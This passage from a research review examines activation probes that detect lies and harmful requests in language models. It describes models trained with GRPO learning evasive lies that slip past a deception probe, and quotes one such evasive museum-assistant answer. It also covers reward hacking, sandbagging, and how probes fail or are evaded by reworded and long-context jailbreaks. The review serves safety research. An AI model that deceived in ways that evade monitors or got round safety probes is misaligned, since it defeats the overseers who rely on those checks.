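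Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy is the whole explanation. As the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, while deception jumped from about 25% to 90%. One possible reason is that GRPO can make one kind of lie dominant if that kind reliably scores higher than the truth, even when the reward model fails to recognise other undetected lies.

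The surviving lies were often evasive. In one test, a museum assistant knew that an exhibit's claim about a company's environmental record was invented, and a visitor asked whether anyone had independently verified the company's efforts. The probe scored a plain lie from the dataset above 0.9999. A model trained with GRPO replied that the exhibit drew on public reports and that no independent verification was required, and the probe scored that reply 0.0006.

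### Training on fixed pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. DPO is called off-policy because the model writes no answers of its own during training, while GRPO is called on-policy because it trains the model on text the model has just written.

With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic TPRs and rose gradually as the TPR fell, without GRPO's sudden jump. If a model lied as often as the labellers preferred lies, the formula above would give a deception rate of 24% at a TPR of 80%. The DPO models came much closer to this kind of linear relationship with TPR than the GRPO models did, which suggests that they learned how often lies won but largely failed to learn which lies the probe missed. GRPO compares the scores of several answers the model writes to the same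 question, while DPO uses one fixed pair per question, which makes it harder for the model to learn what made a lie succeed.

Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend off-policy training when a probe has influenced the labels, although on-policy methods generally produce better models.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, also used a probe to create labels for DPO, but without careful labellers. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, the reply the probe scored as least toxic became the preferred answer and the one it scored as most toxic became the rejected answer. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier chose the pairs. The training probe still had an AUROC of 0.98 afterwards, and a newly fitted probe reached 0.93, compared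 with 0.77 after training on the text classifier's labels.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to distinguish answers by their probe scores favors keeping the features that the probe uses. However, their experiment used only one seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. Toxicity is also usually visible in the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about lies that only a probe could catch.

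### Can the probe still detect the lies?

Cundy and Gleave plotted the probe's scores on answers from three of their trained models, using the original model's activations. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers.

| Training method | TPR when labelling | Answers that were lies | Probe scores on the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Similar to honest answers in the dataset |
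| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Almost all below the threshold, but many well above honest answers |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Clearly raised, although most answers were honest |

In the middle row, the model had learned to stay below the threshold used in labelling, but many of its lies still scored unusually high, so a developer could catch them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. This won't always work. In the last row, a lower threshold would flag many of the DPO model's answers, and 85% of those answers were honest.

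As with any frozen reader, the trained model's own activations may still shift as a side effect. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) checked whether reading the original model had made the results look too good in FAR.AI's follow-up study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. For models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, they fitted new probes to the trained models' activations and measured undetected deception again. The new probes missed about as many lies as the original ones, with differences no larger than the variation between seeds. This fits semantic evasion better than a change that only the old probes would miss. It doesn't show how well the old probes would work on the trained models' own activations.

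Neither FAR.AI study tested both SOLiD and a penalty during reinforcement learning on the same task. There is good reason to expect less representation drift when the probe is used only for labelling, but there is no direct measurement of the difference.

### Staying close to an honest model

The KL penalty turned out to matter for honesty as well as for fluency. In GRPO, the model maximises

$$R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

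where $R$ is the reward, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of a reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much moving costs. Cundy and Gleave's reference model was the original Llama model after ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and they found that it didn't lie at a substantial rate.

At a TPR of about 70%, the result depended heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta$ below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and deception fell steeply as $\beta$ rose. The answers also degenerated at the lowest values. With $\beta$ at 0.001, every answer followed the same template, a note about responding with caution and then vague "initial reports". At a TPR of about 90%, changing $\beta$ made much less difference, probably because the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to reward them reliably. With DPO, changing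 $\beta$ made no significant difference.

A KL penalty can only keep a model close to its reference, so it helps less if the reference has already learned to lie. In one run by Hollinsworth and colleagues, using the 8-billion-parameter model and a TPR of 70%, the original model lied in 30% of its answers, the reference model in 47% and the final model in 74%. Much of the increase came before reinforcement learning began, because some of the preferred answers used for fine-tuning were lies.

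These rates are higher than Cundy and Gleave's partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues used a stricter judge, which also counted misleading omissions. Under the older standard, the same final model's rate was 57.5%. The two standards gave different verdicts on 33 of its 200 answers, and a human annotator agreed with the stricter one in 28 of those cases.

### Does it work better on larger models?

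It wasn't obvious whether SOLiD would improve with scale. Larger models tend to have clearer internal representations, which makes probes more accurate. But a larger reward model may learn the probe's blind spots from fewer examples. Cundy and Gleave had found no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the range to 405 billion parameters with Llama 3 models and tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a close variant of GRPO and adjusted $\beta$ during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference. At a TPR of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was robust at TPRs of 80% and above for Llama and 90% and above for Qwen, but weak or absent at lower TPRs.

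A lie counts as "undetected" here if it scored below 0.999 on the probe, so a lower threshold could still flag some of these lies.

Much of the improvement with scale may come from how often the models deceived before any of this training, rather than from oversight itself getting better. At that point, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often because they made up details that weren't in the background facts. The largest gave deceptive answers less than 20% of the time.

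Hollinsworth and colleagues used a regression to try to separate two influences on how much undetected deception a final model showed: how strongly its reward model preferred undetected lies to honest answers, and how often its reference model already told such lies. Both predicted undetected deception, but in 12 of 14 sets of experiments they could not tell which effect was larger. At TPRs of 80% and below, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies, but larger reference models were more honest, which more than offset that preference. The regression is only suggestive, because model size affects both predictors. If it is right, though, larger models will keep showing less undetected deception only if they continue to start out honest. A large model that began with a tendency to deceive would combine a capable reward model with a bad reference model.

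### Doing without careful labellers

Most of SOLiD's running cost comes from sending flagged answers to careful labellers. A variant called SOLiD-Defer gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without checking it. In Cundy and Gleave's main setting, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, SOLiD-Defer would avoid the need for 48,600 careful labels.

The two versions differ only in how they treat false alarms. Under SOLiD, a careful labeller recognises that a flagged answer is honest, and the answer keeps its reward of +1. Under SOLiD-Defer, the answer gets −1. The SOLiD-Defer labels then favour the lie in the same pair half the time if the probe also flags it, and 95% of the time if the probe misses it.

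Cundy and Gleave saw deception fall as the TPR rose towards 90%, as with ordinary SOLiD, but then increase again, and one model trained at a TPR of 95% lied much more than the others. They suggested that the reward model might be learning from the false alarms what the probe reacts to.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce this. At TPRs of 90% and above, both versions ended with roughly 10% to 20% undetected deception. The result held even with a poorly matched probe that flagged about half of the honest answers. They suggest, but did not test, that the most clearly honest answers were less likely to be flagged, so training still pushed the model towards honesty. In their summary, they nevertheless recommend SOLiD-Defer as a substitute only when the FPR is low, which seems sensible given how little evidence there is for using it when the FPR is high.

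### When the probe's training data doesn't match

So far, the probe had been trained on the same kind of data it later labelled. A developer may have no labelled lies from the task and may need to use a probe trained on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this by training probes on two other datasets: the MASK honesty test and TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple true and false statements.

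Probes fitted on other datasets kept undetected deception about as low as the original probes did, but they flagged far more honest answers. At a true positive rate of 90%, a probe fitted on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Fitting on MASK instead raised this to 3.7% for Llama and to between 43% and 67% for Qwen. Fitting on TrueFalseFacts raised it to 14% for Llama.

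The choice of probe greatly affects how much careful labelling is needed. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 answers are lies. At a TPR of 90%, careful labellers receive 9,000 lies with either probe. With the Qwen probe fitted on DolusChat, they also receive about 1,700 honest answers. With the one fitted on MASK, they receive at least 38,700, so they spend most of their time confirming that honest answers are honest. A developer without labelled lies from the new task also couldn't confirm that the TPR was 90%.

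Even a change in which model wrote the answers can cause this problem. Frontier models wrote the answers in DolusChat. When Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a probe on those answers and used it to label answers written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high true-positive rates. Fitting the probe on the Llama model's own answers largely solved the problem. The researchers advise developers to prioritise representative training data for the probe over almost everything else.

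Getting that data is difficult because the lies models tell on request rarely resemble those they might tell spontaneously. To collect lies from Llama, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually added an instruction to deceive, but the models told a few lies without one. The probe separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. At its normal threshold, it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. These lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so part of the gap may be due to doubtful labels. But SOLiD depends on a high TPR, and a TPR measured on instructed lies could greatly overstate the share of spontaneous lies the probe would catch.

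*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, also reports that across 31 models, lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lying, but every detector based on activations did much worse on models trained to lie. FAR.AI has since built larger collections of deceptive behaviour for fitting probes, including the realistic agent tasks in *SynthDeception* (2026).

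### How realistic is the test?

In DolusChat, anyone who reads the background facts can identify the lie. This makes the experiments easy to score, but a language model reading the text could also identify the lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect it would do so better than a probe. They would like to test SOLiD in settings where the relevant information is hidden from text-only monitors, because a probe would be most useful there.

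The labelling is simplified too. Every pair contains one truthful answer and one lie, whereas real pairs often contain two honest answers of different quality. The simulated labellers' preferences depend only on deception, so the experiments can't show whether SOLiD makes a model less helpful. Hollinsworth and colleagues also didn't test its effect on the model's wider capabilities or study models that reason in writing before answering.

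It is also unclear how much a developer could rely on the KL penalty. Cundy and Gleave point out that recent training runs for reasoning models use ever smaller penalties. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that very aggressive training might move a model further from its reference model than theirs moved, although theirs moved about twice as far as OLMo 3 did in its final training run.

Preference learning is also becoming a smaller part of model training. More of the training now uses tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a program or an answer key determines the reward. This training has no labelling step, so a developer who wanted to use a probe would have to use it at another stage.

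## Can a probe fail when nobody trained against it?

All the experiments so far used the probe's score somewhere in training, but probes also fail without that pressure. Ordinary training can change a model's activations, or change what the model treats as wrong. The data may differ from the examples used to fit the probe. The probe may also never have measured the property it is named for, in which case it can fail even on an unchanged model.

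### Routine fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied the same probes to updated versions. Some updates only quantized the weights, which means storing them at lower precision. Others fine-tuned the model on general instructions, on refusing unsafe requests or on removing personal information from text.

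Quantization did almost no harm to the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of 840 tests and never dropped below 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and about one test in seven ended below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, perhaps partly because some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handled such information. But probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe mostly kept working, even when the fine-tuning targeted refusals.

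AUROC understated the loss in detection at a low false positive rate. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

The information the probes relied on usually survived the updates. When Duan refitted a sample of the probes to the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A map between the old and new versions' activations, fitted without labels by running the same text through both, restored the probes. A map limited to rotation recovered only about half of the loss, so the activations had also changed in other ways.

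Some probes are much more robust. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. One of them complied with 91.7% of harmful requests afterwards, but probes fitted before the fine-tuning still separated harmful from harmless requests in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. Fine-tuning changed the activations, but the two classes stayed separated along the probe's direction. A model can therefore start helping with harmful requests while a probe still distinguishes them from harmless ones.

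That result holds at the last token of the user's request. A few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, just before the answer, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the separation. Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, which may explain why more of them failed.

### When a rewarded behaviour stops looking wrong

Reward can also change how a model judges its own behaviour. Rewarding the hack in Wong and colleagues' coding task could make the model more willing to cheat, or it could change how the model interprets the task, so that writing its own test function seems like a normal part of the answer. In the second case, a deception probe would stop firing without the model concealing anything.

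The most direct evidence for this comes from a comment on *Steering RL Training* (2025), the forum post that introduced the coding task. The commenter gave models a 20-question quiz on whether it is acceptable to override an evaluation. After reward-hacking runs without a probe, the models endorsed overriding on 10 questions, up from 6, and the deception probe's average score on a fixed set of hacks fell by 0.17. After runs with a probe penalty, they endorsed it on 14 questions, and the score fell by about 0.25. If these figures are typical, about two thirds of the fall in the probe's score in the penalised runs would have happened without the penalty.

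The commenter also fine-tuned the original model on hacks from the penalised runs, with no reward and no probe. The score fell by 0.27 and endorsement rose to 12. When the commenter instead fine-tuned it on hacks obtained by prompting the original model, the score fell by 0.13 and endorsement rose to 10. Learning to write hacks may therefore be enough to change both measures.

The rise from 6 to 10 is very weak evidence. It could come from four changed answers, and if those changes were random, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. The quiz also measures what a model says about overriding tests, which may not match what its activations represent while it writes code.

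Some of Wong and colleagues' results also count against the simplest version of this explanation. Their screening runs with probes showed no drift, even though some of the models learned to hack. If learning to write hacks always changed how a model represented them, the scores should have fallen there too. One possible reason they didn't is that the hacks that passed screening already had low scores, so learning them required less change. But that doesn't explain the runs with an in-domain probe, where the activations drifted although the model rarely hacked.

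The evidence that reward can change how models reason about their rules is stronger, though it comes from written reasoning and not from probes. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that came in a particular format. By the end, 92% of its harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure was only 34% for a copy given the same rewards without the rule training. That copy often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimization problem.

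A probe seems more likely to stop firing on the second copy. By contrast, a model that argues its way around a rule has at least represented the rule, so its activations might still show the conflict. Fitting a harmfulness probe before the rewards began and applying it to both copies afterwards would help settle this.

In a cleaner experiment, researchers could train a model to believe something false and check whether a deception probe flagged the model when it repeated the claim. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume such training worked. Models sometimes fail to adopt the intended belief, especially if it is implausible, and what they appear to believe can depend on the context. Without an independent way to establish what the model believes, researchers can't tell whether the probe is wrong when it doesn't flag the claim.

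### Unfamiliar data

A 2026 replication tested how well deception probes transfer between datasets when the model stays the same. It used three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' study: role-playing, insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The researcher ran them through five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and fitted a separate probe for each pairing of model and dataset.

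On held-out examples from the dataset used to fit them, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. In all five models, the role-playing probe had an AUROC of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Reversing its scores would have raised these values to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse them.

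The probes may have learned the format of the data. The role-playing examples are free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. Probes fitted on sandbagging reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on that dataset even in the smallest model, which suggests that the dataset contains an easy shortcut.

These results don't refute the much better ones that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got on Llama-3.3-70B. The 70B model wrote all the text, and a model with 1 billion parameters may not recognise a lie that another model wrote.

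Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that the information a probe missed was often present in the model's activations. They fitted a role-playing probe to Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and on sandbagging, then fitted new probes to each of those datasets.

| Test data | AUROC of role-playing probe | AUROC of probe fitted to the test dataset |
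|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The new probes used only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. When Yoo and Skapars used labelled test data to choose 8 to 15 of these directions, a probe fitted on role-playing did almost as well as the new probes. They also had a language model choose directions without any test data, from descriptions of what each one seemed to represent. Its choices closed 78% of the gap to the best selection on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging.

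On Llama-3.1-8B, the replication's role-playing probe scored 0.157 on sandbagging, compared with 0.606 for Yoo and Skapars' probe. The replication's probe read a layer about a quarter of the way through the model, while theirs read one about halfway. Whether a probe looks weak or reversed may therefore depend on the layer and on how researchers prepare the activations.

Wong and colleagues found the same gap. Probes fitted on other data had AUROCs of only 0.65 on their medical task and 0.68 on their biography task, but probes fitted on examples from those tasks reached 0.91 and 0.92.

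A developer could instead use a separate probe for each kind of deception, but the probe meant for one kind is not always among the best at detecting it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 16 kinds of deception, with a synthetic test set for each. The matching probe beat a general baseline for 12 kinds but was among the three best probes for only 8.

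A probe can score perfectly on new subjects without detecting deception itself. In *Rift* (2026), probes fitted on lies about one subject, such as geography, detected lies about two other subjects with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. But the examples shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template's structure rather than anything specific to deception.

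### When the truth and the expected answer share a label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed how a truth probe can be ambiguous from the start. In a simple game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, it replies with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so the probe can't succeed by reading the letter alone.

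| Secret bit | User | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 0 |

Suppose a developer fits a truth probe on ally trials only, using the secret bit as the label. On those trials the prescribed answer always equals the secret bit, so fitting a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels and produce the same weights. The data therefore can't determine whether the probe detects what is true or what the model is supposed to answer. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing".

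On rival trials the two labels are opposites. If $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the probe's scores on random rival trials with secret bits 1 and 0, then, ignoring ties,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0), \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = P(s_0 > s_1)$$

Either one of the two scores is higher or they tie, and a tie counts as half, so the two AUROCs add up to one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.02 for the truth therefore has one of 0.98 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model has learned.

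Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The trained model lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, across three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 in all three. A linear probe could still read the bit, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

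Jayabahu fitted the mixed probe to rank both ally and rival trials correctly. Reversing the sign of the ally-fitted probe would not achieve this, because the reversed probe would rank rival trials correctly but get ally trials wrong. In the models where the ally-fitted probe inverted, it often ranked trials correctly at earlier layers and inverted only at later ones. This would make sense if the later layers increasingly represent the answer the model is about to give.

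Inversion didn't require reward training. When Jayabahu instructed a copy of Gemma-2-9B without that training to deceive rivals, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.015. Inversion also didn't occur in every trained model. Ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on versions of Llama and Mistral that had learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the secret bit.

A related ambiguity affects probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, as in one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training sets. The label records which instruction the model received, but the model may not have followed it. If a model lies 10% of the time under the honest instruction and 80% under the deceptive one, the label matches whether it lied in only 85% of cases. In one of Jayabahu's controls, probes could distinguish the two instructions even when the responses gave no value for the bit and so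 could not be lies.

### How refitting can create a difference

Refitting the probe whenever the model or its prompt changes may not avoid these problems. If the new fit uses only honest examples, the ambiguity remains, and each fit may resolve it differently.

Jayabahu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by using 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. When an ally-trained probe was refitted for each variant, its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe fitted on a separate reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variants, so the low scores probably don't mean that some prompts reversed the model's representation of the truth.

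For one variant, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so no test on honest examples could have shown which one would track the truth when the model lied. Jayabahu notes that in more realistic tests, Natarajan and colleagues also attribute 70.6% of the variation in their probes' AUROC to the prompts used for fitting.

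Refitting a probe sometimes works better than keeping it fixed. Jayabahu also built a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. Mixed-fitted probes carried over from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while probes refitted to the new task reached 1.000. The refits in Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiments are less vulnerable to the ambiguity in Jayabahu's experiments, because they used labelled examples of both harmful and harmless answers.

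The most important limitation of the main result is that the original game's prompt states the bit, so the mixed-fitted probe may just be reading a retained copy of the prompt. When the model had to infer the bit in this version of the game, the probe performed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models Jayabahu tested this way lied to rivals reliably, so the strongest result still depends on a stated bit.

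The mixed-fitted probe also used about twice as many examples as the ally-fitted one, and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data. The experiments therefore show that a probe could still read the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. They don't show that the model uses the direction the probe found, and adding that direction to the trained Gemma model's activations almost never made it answer truthfully. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

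### Interpreting a silent or inverted probe

An AUROC far below 0.5 on a large enough test shows that the activations contain information related to the label, because a probe that detected nothing relevant would score close to 0.5. That information could be the truth, the expected answer or the format of the text. Jayabahu notes that, in earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues, the mean AUROC of deception probes on unfamiliar data fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never used the probes. Perfect aliasing could produce such a result, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that it did.

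Low probe scores on every text are less informative than inverted scores. There may be nothing to detect, routine fine-tuning may have moved the activations, or the new data may be unlike the old. Neither low scores nor inverted scores are enough to show that a model is concealing something, or that training against the probe caused the failure. To attribute a failure to that training, researchers need to compare the model with one trained in the same way but without the probe, using the same fixed texts.

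If reward can stop a model from treating an act as deceptive, a deception probe is a poor way to prevent that act. A developer who wants to prevent test tampering would do better to train a probe to detect tampering itself, because the training examples are labeled by what the code does, whether or not the model treats it as deceptive.

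## How well do probes withstand adversarial inputs in deployment?

Once a model is in public use, its weights stay fixed and attempts to evade a probe come from users. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can reword the request until the probe misses it, but can't change the activations that the model computes for a given text. Training can change those activations, so a probe that withstands every prompt may still fail after weight updates. Hu, Ward and colleagues point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that monitors that work early in training can stop working later.

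A probe that still works after reinforcement learning may fail against adversarial users. Training tests the probe on text that the model writes while pursuing reward, but an attacker can search for text that the model would never have written.

### How small a change is enough

Suppose an activation $h$ gets a score $s$ from a linear probe, and the alarm threshold is $t$. If $h$ changes by $\delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot \delta$. For a change of a given length, the score falls most when $\delta$ points directly against $w$, and it then falls by $\|w\|$ times the length of $\delta$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of $w$. The smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold therefore has length

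$$\|\delta\|_{\min} = \frac{s - t}{\|w\|}$$

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves the same result for other ways of measuring length.

If a linear probe has $\|w\| = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0, and an activation scores 3, the smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold has length 3 / 0.5 = 6. For an activation with 4,096 entries and a length of 100, this change is 6% of the activation's length. A typical entry is about 1.6 and needs to change by about 0.09. A change of the same length in a random direction would typically move the score by about 0.05, so a probe can be very robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to small changes chosen to lower its score.

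Fitting a probe better can't always remove its vulnerability to adversarial inputs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that when the means of two classes lie close together, any accurate linear classifier must be vulnerable to small changes. A small change can also fool a probe without removing the concept the probe is meant to detect. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that this can happen when an example lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true boundary between the classes.

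### Why a user can't make that change freely

A user can control the activations only through the words of the prompt, and changing one word usually moves the activations in many directions at once. There are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The point exactly 6 units from $h$ in the direction opposite $w$ is almost certainly not one of them.

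Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a version of this for steering, which adds a vector directly to a model's activations. Under their assumptions about how the model was initialised and trained, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the steered activations is zero. They also tested a prompt-recovery algorithm on three small models. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones.

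Tests with direct access to activations can mislead. In one comparison, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand internal disturbances complied with none of 572 harmful prompts under a simple text attack, but complied with 91% of them under steering.

But an attacker can evade the probe without an exact match, because the probe passes every activation that scores below the threshold. Any prompt that produces such an activation is enough, provided that the model still gives a useful answer. The proof doesn't show whether such prompts exist. Mishra and colleagues also found that text could overcome a model's refusals while moving its activations further from the steered ones, so a prompt can have a similar effect to steering without matching its activations.

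Adversarial prompts can evade some monitors. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that optimization could defeat several kinds of monitor that read a model's internal state. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a linear probe on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model. The probe's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts was 0.93, yet it blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had adapted to evade it.

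Simple rewording can be enough to get harmful prompts past an activation monitor. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar kinds of prompt. But when prompts were reworded, one of these monitors, Latent Guard, caught 23% of the harmful ones, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false alarm rate.

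### Finding an attack in a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect requests for cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes read one middle layer, and their training set had only 3,175 prompts, all short except for 41 conversations that gradually turned malicious.

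The test data deliberately differed from this. It included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a request placed before, after or among several code repositories. It also included longer conversations, published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to be harder to recognise. Another model checked that Gemini's answers to the rewritten requests were still harmful.

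| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum after training | 0% | 44% | 3% | 4% |
| Selected probe, maximum over short windows | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

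At this length, a short request has almost no effect on the mean. The attention probe's main weakness in these results was also missed attacks, whereas Kramár and colleagues say they replaced it because of false alarms.

If a probe scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token, false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger the probe. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The selected probe takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single stray token, but a short harmful request can still produce a high score.

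An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. It performed about as well as the selected probe but cost 22 times as much to train.

Pooling helps the probe find a harmful passage only if the passage looks harmful. The selected probe missed 2.4% of the published jailbreaks but 42% of the rewritten requests. Its 26% miss rate on malicious conversations may be partly due to having only 41 training examples, though Flash, which needed no such training, also missed 14%. The probe that took a simple maximum caught nearly all the attacks in both sets but also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security.

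Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, and missed 8.6% of short attacks, the same share as Flash. A developer who gave more weight to missed attacks could catch more of them but would also get more false alarms.

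The cascade with Flash improved the results further. It had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much, but the error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best systems is uncertain. Flash can't catch attacks that the probe confidently passes, and it would miss about a fifth of the rewritten attacks even if it checked them all. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

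### A probe in front of a text classifier

Anthropic uses probes against a narrower threat, universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer most questions in a dangerous field. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe is linear but uses activations from every layer, and it scores the conversation continuously as the model writes.

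Training such a probe raises a labelling problem. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with a perfectly harmless paragraph. An ordinary loss would push the probe to give that paragraph a score halfway between harmless and harmful, because it could lead to either. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ at token $t$, and weighted each token's loss by

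$$\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}}$$

The loss gives almost no weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmless, so the probe isn't penalised for letting the opening paragraph through. It gives a large weight to confident false alarms on harmless exchanges, which suits a system where one alarm stops the answer.

A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the safeguards, none of whom had contributed to the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe almost matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Using fewer layers made the probe worse, as did removing either the averaging or the weighting.

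In the complete system, a score above a low threshold sends the exchange to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, which reads the text. The final score is a weighted average:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

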